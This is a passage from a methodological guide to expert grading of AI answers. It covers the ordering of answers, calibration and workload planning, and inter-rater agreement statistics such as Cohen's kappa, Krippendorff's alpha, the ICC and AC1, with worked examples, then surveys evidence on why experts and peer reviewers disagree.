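Each grader should see the answers to a question in a different random order, because a mediocre answer looks better after a bad one. If the order is random, the average grade for the answers shown first should be about the same as for those shown last. A steady rise or fall means graders are changing their standards as they go. With pairwise grading, the answer on the left should similarly win about half the time.

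Graders can use practice items to agree on what the rubric means before their grades count. Everyone grades the same few answers, which don't appear in the real test, and then discusses where their grades differ. On a contested question, they should discuss only the wording of the rubric. For example, physicists can agree that "names another possible cause" requires more than a passing mention, but they should not be coached into agreeing about the Lifshitz transition.

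After that, the experts should grade alone. If they talk first, a senior member's opinion can influence the others, and nine grades may then reflect one person's view. Discussion is useful afterwards, since one expert may have noticed a false citation that the others missed. Researchers should save the grades from before and after the discussion, and measure agreement on the earlier set. If almost every change moves towards the same person's grades, the group has probably deferred to that person.

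### Sharing out the work

Suppose a project has 60 questions, six systems and nine experts, and collects three grades for every answer. That makes 60 × 6 × 3 = 1,080 grades, or 120 per expert. At 15 minutes per grade, each expert needs 30 hours.

Fifteen minutes per answer may be too little. The instructors in *Exposía* took one to two hours to grade a proposal on 36 criteria and write comments, which is roughly two to three minutes per criterion. The sample rubric requires eight decisions, which would take 13 to 27 minutes at that pace. At 25 minutes per answer, grading time would rise from 30 hours to 50.

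The project can reduce the experts' workload by assigning several experts to some of the questions and only one to each of the rest. Each expert should still grade all six answers to any question they take.

| Assignment | Grades | Average hours per expert | Answers that any two experts both grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts on all 60 questions | 1,080 | 30 | 30 on average |
| Three experts on 12 questions, one on the other 48 | 504 | 14 | 6 |
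| All nine experts on 4 questions, one on the other 56 | 552 | 15.3 | 24 |

The plan with 12 shared questions works because nine people can form 12 groups of three in which every two people meet exactly once. If the experts are numbered 1 to 9, the groups are 123, 456, 789, 147, 258, 369, 159, 267, 348, 357, 168 and 249. Each pair of experts has only six answers in common, which is too few to judge whether those two agree, but the 36 pairs together supply 216 comparisons. The plan with four shared questions supplies 864 comparisons and makes it easier to spot an unusually harsh grader, but with so few questions, one odd question could distort the result.

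The groups can also balance rival views. Suppose the panel has three experts from each of three schools of thought, numbered 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Nine of the 12 groups then contain one person from each school, so they can grade nine contested questions. The other three groups each come from a single school, which gives a rough idea of how much experts within a school agree. A project with more than nine contested questions needs more shared grading.

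Goldberg's team worked on a much larger scale, assigning reviews to 7,740 volunteer graders so as to maximise overlap. The volunteers produced 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews, or about 2.5 per review.

Signs that a grader is tired include spending less time on each answer, writing shorter comments and giving long runs of the same grade. Researchers can check whether experts' standards have changed by having them regrade a few early answers near the end, and can reduce the effects of fatigue by splitting the work into short sessions.

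It is also wise to reserve some of the saved hours for more grading. If experts disagree widely on the shared questions, the single grades on the other 48 are no more trustworthy, and those questions will also need second and third graders.

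## Calculating agreement between graders

Researchers can use several statistics to measure how widely experts disagree, and the same grades can score 0.38 on one and 0.63 on another. In this invented example, experts A and B each graded the same 50 answers from 0 to 2.

| | B gives 2 | B gives 1 | B gives 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 2 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| A gives 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
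| A gives 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 26 | 18 | 6 | 50 |

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which both experts give the same grade. Here it is (20 + 8 + 4) / 50, or 64%.

Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but it depends on what counts as a match. In pairwise grading, researchers have to decide how to treat ties, and in one test of an automated grader this decision changed agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Percentage agreement also includes matches that occur by chance. Two graders who gave mostly 2s without reading the answers would still agree fairly often.

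Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the experts agreed (0.64), and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. We calculate p_e by assuming that each expert keeps their own proportions of 2s, 1s and 0s but assigns them independently. A gives a 2 to 56% of the answers and B to 52%, so both would give a 2 to about 29% of them (0.56 × 0.52).

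| Grade | A's share | B's share | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.2912 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.1152 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.0144 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.4208 |

Kappa is therefore (0.64 − 0.4208) / (1 − 0.4208) = 0.2192 / 0.5792, or 0.38. The experts' 64% agreement is 38% of the way from the 42% expected by chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 would mean they agreed only as often as expected by chance, and a negative kappa would mean they agreed less often than that.

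### Credit for near misses

Kappa counts a 2 against a 1 as a complete disagreement, just like a 2 against a 0. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit. Each size of gap gets a weight w, and the formula compares the weighted disagreement that occurred with the amount expected by chance:

κ_w = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × expected share)

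Linear weights grow in proportion to the gap between two scores, and quadratic weights grow with the square of the gap. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) divides both by their largest possible value. On a 0 to 2 scale, a one-point gap therefore has a linear weight of 1/2 and a quadratic weight of 1/4, and a two-point gap has a weight of 1 in both cases.

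| Gap between the grades | Observed share | Share expected by chance | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.64 | 0.4208 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0.36 | 0.4496 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 points | 0 | 0.1296 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected shares come from multiplying the experts' proportions as before. For a two-point gap, that is 0.56 × 0.12 (A gives 2, B gives 0) plus 0.12 × 0.52 (A gives 0, B gives 2). The three kappas are then:

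- unweighted: 1 − 0.36 / 0.5792 = 0.38
- linear: 1 − (0.5 × 0.36) / (0.5 × 0.4496 + 0.1296) = 1 − 0.18 / 0.3544 = 0.49
- quadratic: 1 − (0.25 × 0.36) / (0.25 × 0.4496 + 0.1296) = 1 − 0.09 / 0.242 = 0.63

The values differ because graders A and B were good at avoiding large disagreements but poor at avoiding small ones. They differed by one point on 18 answers and never by two points, whereas chance would have produced about 22 one-point differences and six or seven two-point differences. Quadratic weights give the most credit for avoiding two-point differences.

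Warrens notes that researchers generally consider the choice of weights arbitrary. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, adds that quadratic-weighted kappa changes with the distribution of scores and the definition of the scale, and that its fixed penalty may not match what the rubric means. For example, on the factual accuracy item in the sample rubric, the difference between 0 and 1 is whether an error undermines the conclusion. That is surely more serious than the difference between a harmless error and none, but linear and quadratic weights both treat the two gaps as equal. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the grades, and publish the full table so that readers can try other weights.

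### More graders, and missing grades

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between one fixed pair of graders. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that using it for anything else gives an invalid estimate "without warning", because the software still returns a number. Fleiss' kappa handles more graders, but it treats grades as unordered categories and needs the same number of grades for every answer.

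Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of graders, several types of scale, and gaps in the data. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between grades of the same answer, and D_e is the average disagreement between grades drawn from the whole pool, whichever answers they belong to. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories, it is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. For numerical grades, it is the squared difference.

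A and B gave 100 grades in all: 54 twos, 34 ones and 12 zeros. With squared differences, D_o is 18 / 50 = 0.36, since 18 answers have a gap of one point. D_e is the average over every possible pair in the pool:

D_e = 2 × (54 × 34 × 1² + 34 × 12 × 1² + 54 × 12 × 2²) / (100 × 99) = 9,672 / 9,900 = 0.977

Alpha is then 1 − 0.36 / 0.977, or 0.63. Treating the grades as unordered categories gives 0.38. An ordinal version, which measures the distance between two grades by how many grades in the pool lie between them, gives 0.57. The first two figures match the quadratic and unweighted kappas because A and B use the three grades in similar proportions.

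Krippendorff's method handles missing grades by comparing every pair of grades that an answer received. An answer with m grades has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair has a weight of 1/(m − 1) so that every grade has the same influence. If three experts give an answer 2, 2 and 1, each of its six ordered pairs has a weight of 1/2. An answer with a single grade has no pairs, so it is excluded. In Krippendorff's own example, four observers rate 12 items with seven ratings missing, and alpha is 0.74 when the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 when they are treated as ranks and 0.85 when they are treated as numbers.

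If three experts each grade the answers to 12 shared questions, as in the previous section's plan, the agreement calculation would use 72 answers and 216 grades. The 288 answers that only one expert grades would be left out.

In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted grades from simulated data to test the effect of missing grades. With half the grades gone, alpha was within 1% of the true value on average, while Fleiss' kappa, which must discard every answer with a missing grade, was off by more than 20%. But they deleted grades at random. If experts skip the answers they find hardest to judge, alpha will overstate agreement, which is a reason to assign answers to experts instead of letting them choose.

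### The intraclass correlation

When researchers plan to average grades or compare systems' scores, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is often more useful. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error variance)

The difference between A's and B's grades for an answer has a variance of 0.366. Both experts contribute to that, so the error variance of one expert is half of it, 0.183. The average of their two grades has a variance of 0.402 across the answers. Subtracting half of one expert's error variance, 0.091, leaves 0.310 as the variance due to differences between the answers themselves. The ICC is 0.310 / (0.310 + 0.183), or 0.63.

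Quadratic-weighted kappa is also 0.63, and this is no accident. Warrens cites proofs that it can be read as an intraclass correlation.

| Design | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two graders, both grade every answer, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two graders, both grade every answer, ordered grades | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more graders, the same number for every answer, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
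| Any number of graders, ordered grades or gaps in the data | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores that researchers will average or compare | Intraclass correlation |

### When nearly every answer passes

Suppose two experts grade 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 90 of them, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the answers. Each passes 95%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

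This happens with real data. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled answers by the treatment each answer recommended. For one label, the models nearly always chose "false", so they agreed on a high percentage of answers, but their kappas were low because they didn't agree on which answers deserved "true". As models improve and most answers get full marks, grades for AI answers could easily show the same pattern.

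Many statisticians call this a paradox and blame the chance term, p_e. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter, objects that p_e is a probability of agreement only if the two graders' verdicts are independent. Competent graders' verdicts aren't independent, because both graders have read the same answer. The chapter argues that some agreements may well be due to luck, but certainly not all.

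Still, the kappa of −0.05 reflects a real problem. Each expert failed five answers, but they never failed the same one, so the 90% agreement is misleading if the project needs them to find bad answers. However, kappa depends on very few answers here. If the experts had failed one answer in common, with each still failing five, kappa would have been 0.16. With two in common, it would have been 0.37. A sample with so few failures can't show whether the experts agree about failures, whichever statistic the researchers use.

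Other coefficients keep kappa's formula, or nearly so, and change the chance term. Scott's pi uses the two graders' pooled proportions. Brennan and Prediger's coefficient sets p_e to 1/q, where q is the number of grades on the scale. Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses

p_e = [sum of π(1 − π) over the grades] / (q − 1)

where π is the pooled share of each grade. For the pass/fail example, this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, far below kappa's 0.905.

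| Statistic | The 50 answers | The 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 64% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Scott's pi | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Brennan and Prediger | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a statistic such as AC1 when one outcome makes up more than 60% of the grades. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that AC1's chance term is actually the *disagreement* expected from independent graders. As a result, for a given percentage agreement, AC1 rises as the grades become more lopsided, even though agreement also becomes easier. They give the example of two raters who each pass 90% of the cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement those totals allow. Kappa is −0.11 but AC1 is still 0.76, which makes it hard to see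 how AC1 is useful.

Brennan and Prediger's coefficient has a different weakness, which is that unused grades can inflate it. If the pass/fail scale had a third grade that neither expert ever used, the coefficient would rise from 0.80 to 0.85 without any change in their verdicts. The handbook chapter dismisses this objection on the ground that adding dummy categories is malpractice, but a scale designed in good faith can also include a grade that is rarely needed.

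None of these alternatives solves the problem of a lopsided sample. It is better to report kappa or alpha beside the raw percentage, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, and to give the agreement on each grade separately. In the pass/fail example, the separate figures are more informative than any of the coefficients because they show that the other expert matched 180 of the 190 passing grades (95%) and none of the ten failing grades.

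### Severity and random error

Two graders can disagree on every answer because one is always a point stricter. This calls for a different remedy from erratic grading, so researchers should separate the two. Suppose three graders score four answers out of 10:

| Answer | P | Q | R | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| X | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Z | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
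| Mean | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A mixed model splits each grade into four parts:

grade = overall mean + effect of the answer + severity of the grader + remainder

For example, P's grade for W is 5 − 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. W is 2 points worse than the average answer, P is 2 points more generous than the average grader, and 1 point remains unexplained.

Eight of the twelve grades have a remainder of 1 or −1, and the other four have none. The squared remainders add up to 8, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a remainder variance of 1.33. The answers' means (3, 4, 6 and 7) have a variance of 3.33. This includes a third of the remainder variance, because each mean averages three grades, so the variance between answers is 3.33 − 0.44 = 2.89. The graders' means (7, 5 and 3) have a variance of 4, which includes a quarter of the remainder variance because each averages four grades. The variance in severity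 is therefore 4 − 0.33 = 3.67.

Severity is therefore the largest source of variation in the table. Whether it should count as error depends on how the project will use the grades. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (2022), distinguish two versions of the ICC:

- agreement: 2.89 / (2.89 + 3.67 + 1.33) = 0.37
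- consistency: 2.89 / (2.89 + 1.33) = 0.68

The agreement version is right when the absolute score matters. With a pass mark of 7, for example, P passes two answers, Q passes one and R passes none. The consistency version is right when only the ranking matters and the same people grade everything. No grader in the table puts W or X above Y or Z. A consistency figure above the agreement figure suggests a systematic difference between graders, as *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) shows.

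Papers should say which form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) they report. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) calculated six forms from one table of four judges' ratings of six items. The three forms for a single judge's rating gave 0.17, 0.29 and 0.71. The 0.17 comes from a formula for studies in which different judges rate each item. The 0.29 counts differences in the judges' severity as disagreement, and the 0.71 ignores them.

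Severity also affects rankings when different experts grade different answers, because an answer can score well by being assigned lenient graders. Ten Hove and colleagues therefore count a fraction q of the severity variance as error. This fraction ranges from 0, when the same experts grade every answer, to 1/k, when no two answers share a grader, where k is the number of grades per answer. For the 12 shared questions in the previous section's plan, q is about 0.23, not far below the maximum of 0.33. This value applies to comparisons across questions. When researchers compare the systems on a single question, severity cancels out because the same three experts grade all six answers.

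In a later article, *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (2025), Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark compared three ways of fitting such models when each grader rates only a planned subset. They preferred maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that make the observed grades most probable.

Once researchers have estimated each grader's severity, they can adjust for it by taking 2 points off P's grades and adding 2 to R's. This makes the grades comparable but doesn't show whose standard was right. R may have given lower grades because only R checked the references.

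The remaining variation in grades mixes lapses of attention with stable opinions, such as a physicist's dislike of one argument. No statistical model can distinguish the two if each expert grades each answer only once. To separate them, researchers would have to ask the experts to grade some of the answers again.

### What averaging gains

Averaging several experts' grades reduces random error. Suppose one expert's grades have a reliability of ρ, meaning that a share ρ of their variance reflects the answers and 1 − ρ is error. If k experts grade every answer and their errors are independent, averaging leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

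ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If ρ is 0.4, three experts give (3 × 0.4) / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, and six give 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.80.

| Number of experts | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.90 |

The gain from adding experts shrinks as the panel grows. Going from one expert to three adds 0.27, while going from six to nine adds only 0.06. A project with a fixed number of grades may do better to have three experts grade more questions than to have nine experts grade fewer.

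A high reliability for an average can also hide how unreliable the individual grades are. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated people's interpersonal warmth. The average rating had a reliability of 0.90, but a single observer's rating had a reliability below 0.30 (the formula implies 0.23). The study's author didn't report the lower figure and went on to draw conclusions about single observers. An AI lab could make the same mistake by validating a panel's average and then hiring one expert to do the grading.

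The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose 40% of the variance in each expert's grades reflects the soundness of the answer, 30% reflects a shared preference for long answers, and 30% is independent error. The shared preference makes the experts agree more, so researchers who compared their grades would estimate a reliability of 0.7, and the formula would predict 0.93 for six experts. But averaging doesn't remove the shared preference, so soundness accounts for only 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.05), or 53%, of the variance in the average of six grades. With an unlimited number of such experts, it would still account for only 57%. The NeurIPS experiment with padded reviews suggests that a shared preference for length is a realistic concern.

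### Confidence intervals and labels

A kappa from 50 answers is only a rough estimate. The kappa of 0.38 in the main example has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.61 under a standard large-sample formula, so agreement could be anywhere from barely better than chance to fairly good.

Researchers can also get an interval by bootstrapping. They draw 50 answers at random from the original 50, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each answer keeps both of its grades. They calculate kappa for this new sample, repeat the process 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

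The choice of what to draw greatly affects the intervals. Zapf's team also tried a method of Krippendorff's that draws individual pairs of grades and ignores which ones belong together. In simulations with 100 rated items, its intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time instead of 95%. The usual formula for Fleiss' kappa also gave intervals that were too narrow, and Gwet argues in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that it should never be used to calculate them.

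In a study like the superconductivity panel's, six systems answer each question. A badly worded question could make the experts disagree about all six answers, so the answers are not independent evidence. The researchers should sample whole questions, keeping all of each question's answers and grades together.

Researchers who want a result that applies to experts in general should resample graders as well as questions. With nine experts, each new sample would consist of nine draws from the panel, with replacement, and a fresh draw of questions. An expert drawn twice would agree perfectly with themselves, so the calculation has to leave out those pairs.

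Three graders are too few for this to work well, and leaving out one grader at a time is more informative. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) did this with three examiners who had graded 15 essays from the Thai bar exam. The reported ratios imply an alpha of about 0.36 for the full panel, but without one of the examiners it was 0.76. Keeping all three examiners but removing three disputed answers to one question raised it to 0.73. An interval based only on resampling the answers would not have shown how much the result depended on that one examiner.

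Papers often describe these numbers in words. On the scale that *Beyond Holistic Scores* uses, 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". On that scale, the same grades from A and B show fair agreement with unweighted kappa, moderate agreement with linear weights and substantial agreement with quadratic weights. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis, one pair of raters had moderate agreement according to kappa (0.565) but substantial according to AC1 (0.757).

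Numerical thresholds for acceptable agreement also vary. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* cites a minimum kappa of 0.60 as one industry standard but notes that many texts set it at 0.80. *Measurement Without Validity* requires an alpha of at least 0.80 before anyone relies on the grades to deploy a system. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), which compares human and AI diagnoses of students' mistakes in mathematics, uses 0.70 but says that this isn't a universal threshold. Zapf and colleagues advise caution with any general cut-off, because the coefficients depend on how common each category is.

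How much agreement a project needs depends on the decision it has to make. If one expert's grades have a reliability of 0.4, they are far too noisy to decide whether a particular answer passes. They might still show which of two systems is better over several hundred questions, if the gap is large and the experts don't share a bias towards one system.

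## Finding out why experts disagree

An agreement statistic shows how much experts disagree, but not why. The reason matters because a remedy for one kind of disagreement can make another kind worse. Low agreement also doesn't prove that a grading project went wrong, since scientists often disagree when they judge one another's work.

### How much scientists agree about each other's work

Journals usually ask two or more researchers to review a paper independently. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 agreement figures from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation for a single review was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between the papers. In the studies that reported kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, the average was 0.17.

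Even 0.34 may be too high. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, perhaps because small studies that find low agreement often go unpublished. The average is 0.23 when larger studies are given more weight. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that reports of high agreement are less credible than reports of low agreement.

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees to test whether they would reach the same decisions, instead of comparing single reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the earlier experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the later one.

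| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same, if committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa, calculated from the two rows above | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The 23% split understates how much the committees disagreed about which papers to accept, because most of their agreement was about rejections. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

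Some of these splits were trivial. The 2021 committees could flag a decision as one that might go up or down a level. If we count a split as agreement whenever such a flag would have closed the gap, the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. Any pass mark can turn a tiny difference of opinion about a borderline answer into a pass from one grader and a fail from another.

### How much they agree about AI output

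For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers who work on language processing. Of these, 49 wrote one research idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; some did both. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generated ideas on the same topics. The study compared the 49 human ideas with the 49 that the system ranked highest and with a second set of 49 that one of the authors picked from its output. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and the same author checked that the human ideas had kept their content. The reviewers didn't know where an idea came from. They wrote 298 reviews, scoring ideas from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality.

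The reviewers gave the system's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The gap remained when Si and colleagues compared each reviewer's average for AI ideas with the same reviewer's average for human ones, so lenient reviewers don't explain it. (Whether the ideas would work is a separate question, which the team planned to test by having researchers carry them out.)

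The reviewers agreed much less about individual ideas. Si's team randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group's scores matched. They matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR, a similar conference, in 2024. Ideas may be harder to judge than finished papers because they have no results yet. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed the novelty scores for 98 of the ideas and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the two halves of the reviewers. A panel like this can show which source produces more novel-looking ideas on average, but it is a poor guide to which idea to pursue.

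In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 natural science papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently judged each of 908 of the criticisms, without a practice session.

| Question about the criticism | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 |
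| How significant is it (three levels)? | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 |

Kim and colleagues are too generous in calling the agreement on correctness almost perfect. They prefer the AC1 coefficient, which gives 0.82, but their figures imply that both scientists accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected 36, and the two disagreed on the other 129. Both therefore rejected fewer than a quarter of the 165 criticisms that at least one of them thought wrong. The scientists usually agreed on which criticisms were sound, but a project that relied on one of them to find the bad ones would get quite different results with the other.

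Agreement can be much higher. In a 2026 immunology study, *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models*, 20 experts graded 480 AI responses, with two experts grading each response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71, and the two experts' total scores typically differed by one point. *InsightPro* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 between the scores that three experts gave 72 AI research ideas. The experts agreed least about soundness, which is a problem for grading reasoning.

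A low coefficient may also mean that the answers were too similar to tell apart. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports a negative intraclass correlation for experts' overall grades of AI research plans, and lists this as one possible cause. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case in 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers' scores were closest together at one funder, yet a single review there had the lowest reliability, 0.18, because most applications got similar scores. Researchers should therefore look at the actual gaps between grades before explaining a low coefficient.

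### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips: a grader overlooks or misreads something | The grader gives a different grade on a second blind reading, or after seeing the overlooked fact | Have graders check facts and correct their grades; use more graders |
| Severity: one grader is stricter | That grader's scores are lower for nearly every answer, but the ranking is much the same | Give examples of each grade; have each grader score every system; adjust the scores |
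| Weights: graders value the criteria differently | They agree on the separate criteria but not on the overall grade | Fix the weights in advance, or report each criterion |
| Scientific dispute | Grades follow the experts' stated views, but only on contested questions, and survive an exchange of reasons | Report each school of thought separately |

Severity is the easiest cause of disagreement to correct, but it explains little of the disagreement in peer review. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 NeurIPS scores into 1.28 for quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for each reviewer's own opinion. Severity makes up about 16% of the variance that comes from reviewers (0.24 out of 1.51). Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's leniency or strictness would reduce disagreement about grants by only 1.5%. Most of the rest is specific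 to one reviewer and one piece of work, so it could be a slip, a difference in how reviewers weight the criteria or a real dispute.

The NeurIPS organisers tried to find out why their two committees disagreed by showing senior members of each committee the other's reviews of papers with split decisions. They received replies about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of replies, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some comments described oversights, where only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Others described experts who knew the same facts but disagreed about how much a contribution was worth.

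When graders give one overall score, a likely cause of disagreement is that they weight the criteria differently. In Si and colleagues' study, the overall score correlated 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility. A reviewer who cared about feasibility could have agreed with a colleague on all four criteria and still given the idea a very different overall score. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this happened at NeurIPS, and recommend scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, then combining the scores using a formula agreed by the whole committee.

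Experts who apply different standards can look as if they differ only in how harshly they grade. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Despite a 90-minute practice session, the reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria. It was lowest for how clearly a response set out the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the responses a 2 out of 5, while another gave 3s, 4s and 5s.

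Adding two points to the strict psychiatrist's grades would have brought the averages together but hidden why they differed. In interviews, this psychiatrist explained that to earn a high grade, a response had to say outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient psychiatrist accepted a suggestion to seek professional help. Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to conflicting clinical philosophies, which they think better measurement can't resolve. But a better rubric could at least narrow the disagreement. If it scored the statement and the referral separately, both psychiatrists would probably give the same marks and disagree only about whether the statement should be compulsory.

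Experts who know more about a topic do not necessarily agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues found that disagreement was about 15% higher among specialists in an application's topic than among general panel members, the opposite of what they expected. Specialists may see more issues on which informed people differ. They may also have received harder applications, a possibility the study couldn't rule out.

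### When equal averages mean different things

Suppose six physicists grade the argument in each of three answers about the specific-heat peak. Three of the physicists think the peak points to a quantum critical point, and the other three prefer the Lifshitz explanation.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 0s, 1s and 2s | 3, 0, 3 | 0, 6, 0 | 3, 0, 3 |
| Average of all six | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
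| Average of those who accept the critical point | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average of those who prefer the Lifshitz explanation | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Everyone finds B mediocre. A's average is also mediocre, but one camp considers it good and the other considers it bad. C has the same grades as A, but each camp is divided over it, so the dispute about the critical point is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. C may contain a false citation that only three of the physicists checked, and their comments might reveal this.

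A published result should include at least the counts and the averages by camp. It should also say how many experts are in each camp, because a small panel can split along camp lines by luck. Suppose there are two camps of three experts, and three of the six experts give a 2. There are 20 ways to choose those three, and in two of them all three come from the same camp, so a perfect split would happen 10% of the time by chance.

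Grading more answers with the same six people doesn't remove the problem. The three who accept the critical point might also happen to be the three who like long answers, and would then disagree with the others every time. With five experts in each group, the chance of such a coincidence falls to 2 in 252, or 0.8%. Uncontested questions also provide a check, because if the same two groups disagree on those, the cause is something other than the critical point.

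### Should experts settle their differences?

One way to settle a disagreement is adjudication, in which another expert decides. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored 360 AI answers about prepared medical cases, giving each a score out of 24. A third expert decided the scores for the 18 answers with the largest gaps, which ranged from 3 to 8 points, and the researchers averaged the two experts' scores for the rest. Adjudication takes little work and is sensible when the adjudicator can check who is right. The two experts agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97, so large gaps were rare and may well have been slips.

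Adjudication would be a bad way to grade Answer A. The adjudicator would give it a 2 if they accepted the critical point and a 0 if they did not, and a reader who saw only that grade would not know that half the panel disagreed with it.

Discussion has a similar weakness, since a senior member's mistake can spread to the whole panel. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that panel members may agree after discussion because they defer to authority, and that a single panel score hides how much they disagreed. Cortes and Lawrence argue that scattered errors can be better than consistent ones, because scattered errors don't always penalise the same kind of paper.

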